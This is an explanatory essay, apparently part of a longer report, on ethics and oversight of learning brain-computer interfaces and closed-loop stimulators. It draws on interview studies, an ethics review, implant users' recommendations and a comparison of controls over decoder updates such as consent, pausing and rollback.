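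Users may also blame themselves for errors. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had tried brain-computer interfaces in research studies. Two had implants. Two others, who used scalp electrodes, said they got annoyed with themselves after a wrong command because they assumed they hadn't concentrated properly. Users often couldn't tell what the real cause was. If an overnight update had caused the errors, someone who thinks this way might try harder instead of reporting a fault, and the next day's training data would reflect that extra effort.

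A stimulator can affect the mood and judgement a patient relies on to notice changes. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) warns that people with brain implants can become estranged from themselves without perceiving it. A partner or close friend may notice first, so it makes sense to give them a way to contact the clinic too, if the patient agrees.

### What 20 clinicians wanted to know

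With the right information, clinicians could catch some of what users miss. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) asked 20 specialists in Germany and Switzerland (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists) what they would want to know about an AI system that controls a closed-loop device. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average, and the researchers grouped the answers by theme.

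| View | Clinicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Had their strongest concerns about the output: whether it is safe, relevant and good for the patient | 11 |
| Saw little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm | 9 |
| Found charts and summary statistics of the training data helpful | 9 |
| Wanted AI to support clinical judgement, not replace it | 8 |
| Wanted clearly defined safety boundaries | 7 |
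| Doubted that training data capture the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Showed spontaneous interest in formal explanation tools, such as rankings of the most influential inputs | 3 |

The seven who wanted safety boundaries worried about outputs that could be dangerous in a particular situation, such as while the patient is driving. Several participants wanted hard limits that an algorithm could not exceed when adjusting stimulation. This supports the case for clinician-set limits, and the participants are the kind of people who would have to set them. But a minimum and maximum current would not be enough to cover the driving example, because a change that is harmless when the patient is sitting at home could be dangerous when they are driving.

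The study is good evidence that some specialists have these concerns, but it can't show how common they are. The interviews were only partly structured, so a clinician who didn't mention safety boundaries may still want them. Schopp and colleagues found participants through publications, a registry of stimulation centres and personal referrals, and all the participants had published in the field. Only two of the 26 women they contacted took part. Even if the sample had been random, seven out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 59% of all clinicians. The participants also had little practical experience with AI-based closed-loop devices, because few closed-loop devices in clinical use rely on AI.

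One participant described an algorithm that identified a hormone level as an important predictor. The hormone was only a sign that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very ill. Doctors could spot this because they know what hormones do. As Schopp and colleagues point out, few clinicians can read raw brain recordings, so a similar mistake in a stimulator would be harder to recognise.

Clinicians also said they trusted a system more when its recommendations matched their own intuition. That is reasonable, but it would not have exposed the heartbeat artefact in the Bern tennis player, because a stimulator that tracks the heartbeat can produce a convincing daily pattern.

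If a device learns from one patient, it would help clinicians to know which days of data the latest update used, where the labels came from and whether the patient was ill or on different medication at the time. Whether the training data represent similar patients matters less, because the data come from the patient being treated.

### Ethics approval without much ethical discussion

Starke and Ienca also worked with Haag and colleagues on *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of 66 peer-reviewed studies that tested closed-loop devices on people. The reviewers looked for mentions of ethics and judged how deeply each study addressed ethical questions.

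Only one of the 66 studies included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. When the others mentioned ethics, it was mostly to state that an ethics board had approved the study or that the researchers had followed regulations. Haag and colleagues describe this as a gap between compliance and reflection. For example, a paper can report that a board approved the trial without explaining whether participants could refuse a change to the algorithm or, if they couldn't, why that was acceptable.

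The figure of one in 66 probably makes researchers look more careless than they were. Some studies discussed autonomy, privacy or the balance of risks and benefits in technical terms, without calling them ethical issues, and 56 addressed adverse effects. A separate ethics section wouldn't necessarily have protected anyone. The figures on quality of life are more revealing, because every study examined whether the device worked, but only nine reported measuring quality of life before treatment and 15 afterwards. Asking patients whether their lives have improved is one of the few ways to check a device without relying on its signals.

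The review is less informative about communication devices. Of the 66 studies it lists, 59 tested stimulators for the brain or the vagus nerve, and none tested a speech decoder. Some of the studies also seem to cover the same people, since three list an identical group of 256 patients with epilepsy.

### What implant users ask for

On 10 November 2026, the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group led by people who have taken part in implant trials, published its recommendations in *OUR BCI* (2026). They came out of a year of online discussions between coalition members and two Canadian academics. Ian Burkhart, the coalition's founder, is paralysed from the chest down and had a 96-electrode implant for seven and a half years. It let him move his arm again, but surgeons removed it in 2021 after an infection, and he lost the movement, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises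 a report by MIT Technology Review.

The recommendations cover 13 areas, including informed consent. They say people considering a trial should get help judging its credibility, data practices and plans for after the trial, and should be able to talk to people who have taken part in one. The coalition also wants doctors to stop withholding information about trials, and says that sharing it need not count as a recommendation to enrol. It wants research teams, where possible, to turn all the relevant recommendations into written plans that set out responsibilities, timelines, committed funding and how the team will deal with participants.

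The coalition regards brain data as the participant's personal information. Newsroom America reports that the coalition wants participants to have access to their data at any time and to be free to share it with their own doctors, regardless of any nondisclosure agreement. This would be especially useful with a learning device, because someone who suspected a bad update could ask an outside expert to look at the recordings. US law guarantees little protection for such data. The Record reports that four states have laws specifically protecting consumers' neural data, but state consumer privacy laws don't cover research studies, and the federal health privacy law doesn't always cover them either.

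When a trial ends, the coalition wants researchers to maintain the implants for a reasonable period, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal surgery, and set aside money to support them through it. *Post-Trial Access to Device Maintenance* (2026) notes that the stakes can be high because some implants restore lost abilities. For a decoder that learns, maintenance would have to include the software. If the engineers leave and learning stops, the decoder slowly goes out of date. If learning continues without them, nobody checks the changes, which may be worse.

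Neither the coalition's introduction to the recommendations nor Newsroom America's account mentions software updates, which suggests that updates were not a main concern. Newsroom America also says that some of the guidelines are vague and that only a small group gave feedback. The coalition plans to revise the document, and the question of who can refuse an update would fit under consent.

In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) make an argument about removing implants that partly applies to updates. A person may agree before surgery that doctors can remove the implant when the trial ends, but years later they may depend on it and feel that it is part of them, which they couldn't have known in advance. Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to ask for consent again periodically, and to let people leave a study without automatically losing the implant. Similarly, someone who agrees on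 the first day to "automatic improvements" doesn't yet know what it is like to lose a decoder they have mastered. The argument is weaker for updates, though, because a device can store the old decoder and restore it, while removing an implant requires surgery.

### Who caused the action, or the mood

Some people think a device that adapts to its user gives that person more control, while others think the adaptation makes it harder to tell whether the user or the device is acting. Interviews with users provide evidence for both views.

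In Kögel and colleagues' study, everyone who managed to operate an interface felt that they were the one acting. Zhao and Lin quote a woman with an implant who said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people whose implants warned them of epileptic seizures, using an algorithm fitted to each person's recordings. Four said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one of those four said she had found herself through it.

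Another of the six had the opposite experience. Her device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. She had thought of herself as someone without epilepsy, and the warnings kept contradicting this. The implant didn't stimulate her brain, so information alone was enough to cause the distress. The sixth patient ignored the warnings.

In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised similar concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One suggested that patients see a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of who they are, so automatic adjustment may be more troubling in psychiatry. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* notes that conventional stimulation relies on the patient's own assessment for feedback, while a closed-loop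 device uses recorded brain activity. A patient who doesn't feel right may therefore have to dispute the device's data.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the feeling of control from actual control. Kögel and colleagues found that people felt like the agent when the output matched what they had intended. One man estimated that this happened about 95% of the time, and he felt in charge even when it didn't. But in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of a consumer headset felt only partial or low control and attributed some of the result to the computer. A language model can also make the output match the intention. If it correctly predicts most of a sentence, the user may feel fully in control even though the brain signals contributed very little. Interviews are therefore good evidence of how a device feels to use, but they only weakly indicate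 whether the user or the software produced a particular output.

The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that a German survey found strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through an interface, and that users themselves tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions. Kögel and colleagues' interviews are more mixed, since some users blamed themselves. One man said he felt responsible for what he did on purpose but "not quite" for system errors, which seems the most sensible answer.

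To apply his distinction, someone has to find out which of the two happened. Suppose a speech device accepts a job offer that its user meant to refuse. If the user read and confirmed the sentence, they are at least partly responsible for the mistake. If the device spoke the sentence at once, and the previous decoder would have read the same signals correctly, the overnight update is more likely the cause. Finding this out requires the device to record which decoder was running, what the decoder produced before the language model changed it, and whether the user confirmed the result.

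A device's effect on mood is harder to judge because there is no intended output to compare it with. Haag and colleagues found four reports of suicidality-related events in people with epilepsy stimulators. In one, 9.8% of participants had such events, most of them people with a history of depression. Another found no significant difference between real and sham stimulation. Such a comparison can show whether stimulation raises the average risk, but not whether the device is causing a particular patient's low mood. The patient's clinician could learn more by keeping the settings fixed for a period and monitoring the patient's mood, while treating the low mood as urgent whatever its cause.

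### What each control asks of the user

| Control | What it is good for | Burden on the user | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of each update | Linking a sudden change to its cause | Reading a short message | The user stops reading them |
| Consent to each update | Refusing a change at a bad time | A decision every time | The user has nothing to base the decision on |
| Consent to a class of updates | Allowing routine refits but not new abilities | One longer conversation, repeated occasionally | The class is too broad |
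| Pausing learning | Keeping an unusual day out of the training data | One action, and remembering to undo it | The signals drift during the pause |
| Restoring an earlier decoder | Undoing a bad update | Recognising the problem and choosing a version | The old decoder no longer fits |
| Remote review by a clinician | Catching a slow decline | Little effort, but less privacy | The clinician sees only what the device records |

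Asking users to consent to every update becomes unworkable when updates are frequent. If each decision takes 20 seconds, a decoder that updates nightly would take up about two hours of the user's time a year. One that updates every 90 seconds, as SmoothBatch can, would require 380 decisions in a 9.5-hour day, which would take more than two hours. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warns in its work on data from these interfaces that too many choices could confuse or overwhelm users. Their consent would also mean little, because nobody can tell from a table of new weights whether the updated decoder will be better.

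Consent to a class of updates seems more promising. A user could agree to nightly refits for the same task but require the device to ask permission before it starts to decode imagined speech or train on a new kind of label. This resembles a change control plan, except that the user and the regulator both set the boundaries. Following Zhao and Lin, the clinic could ask for consent again after the first few months, when the user knows what the updates feel like.

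Patients with Medtronic's stimulator can already pause its adaptive mode, but people don't always use the controls they have. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, every patient had a remote control, but most were somewhat confused about how or how often to use it. Those with more recent surgery tended to avoid it, and one man let his wife operate it. Another used his skilfully to adjust stimulation as his medication wore off. A clinic could have users practise pausing and restarting learning before they go home, and the device could remind them when learning has been paused for a week.

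Restoring an earlier decoder requires more judgement, especially if the device doesn't do it automatically. Users would find it easier to choose between yesterday's decoder and the clinic's than from a list of 200 dates. To compare the current decoder with an older one, the user could copy the same 50 words with each, which would take a couple of minutes at T15's usual speed. A test this short would reveal a disastrous update but not a slightly harmful one.

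A carer who restores a decoder for the user changes how that person talks, and may not be able to ask first. Ideally, the user would decide in advance who may do this and in what circumstances.

Remote review moves most of the work to the clinic. Spending five minutes on each of 100 users would take a clinician more than eight hours a week, so software would have to pick out the cases that need attention. The device's data would still be incomplete. Tu argues that clinical examinations, scans, device checks and patients' own outcomes each capture different parts of the safety record, and that clinicians need to read them together.

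Letting clinicians read a decoder's logs reduces the user's privacy. A speech decoder's log could include arguments with a spouse or complaints about the clinician reading it. For routine checks, the clinic could receive only error counts, update dates and results from text-copying tests, and ask the user's permission before opening any real conversation.
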